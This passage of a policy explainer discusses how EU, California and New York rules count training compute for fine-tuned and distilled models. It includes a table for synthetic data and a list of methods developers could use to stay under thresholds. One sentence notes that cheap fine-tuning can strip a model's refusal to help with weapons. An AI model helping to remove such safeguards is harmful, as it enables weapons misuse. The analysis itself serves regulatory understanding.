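Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify Llama without counting as a provider. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The rule keeps thousands of small companies from counting as providers, but a modification that takes little compute can still be dangerous, for instance if it removes a model's refusal to help with weapons.

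SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning by the developer. Read literally, this rule might make a start-up a frontier developer if it spends $1,000 adapting an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

#### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT for about 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Published figures for such models usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. This makes small models look more efficient than they are and probably inflates some estimates of technical progress.

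Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them.

| What the regulator counts | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| Also writing the trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Also training Llama | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 390% |

The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data towards training compute, so the second row is the minimum total. The developer may be unable to calculate this figure if it bought the text from a company that keeps the size of its model secret. Using the third row would rank the small model as riskier than Llama itself, which is reasonable if the small model learned nearly everything Llama can do but absurd if it learned only to summarise emails.

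New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act that it first passed. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the prices assumed earlier. It thus lowered the threshold for distilled models by a factor of nearly 30, without adding the larger model's full training compute to their total.

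Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They don't expect any list of rules to last. Each definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that technically comply, and new methods can appear within a year. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a leading model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and relying on extra computation when people use the model. Developers already do most of these to save money, so a regulator who finds a capable model with a low compute figure often can't tell whether the developer meant to avoid the law.
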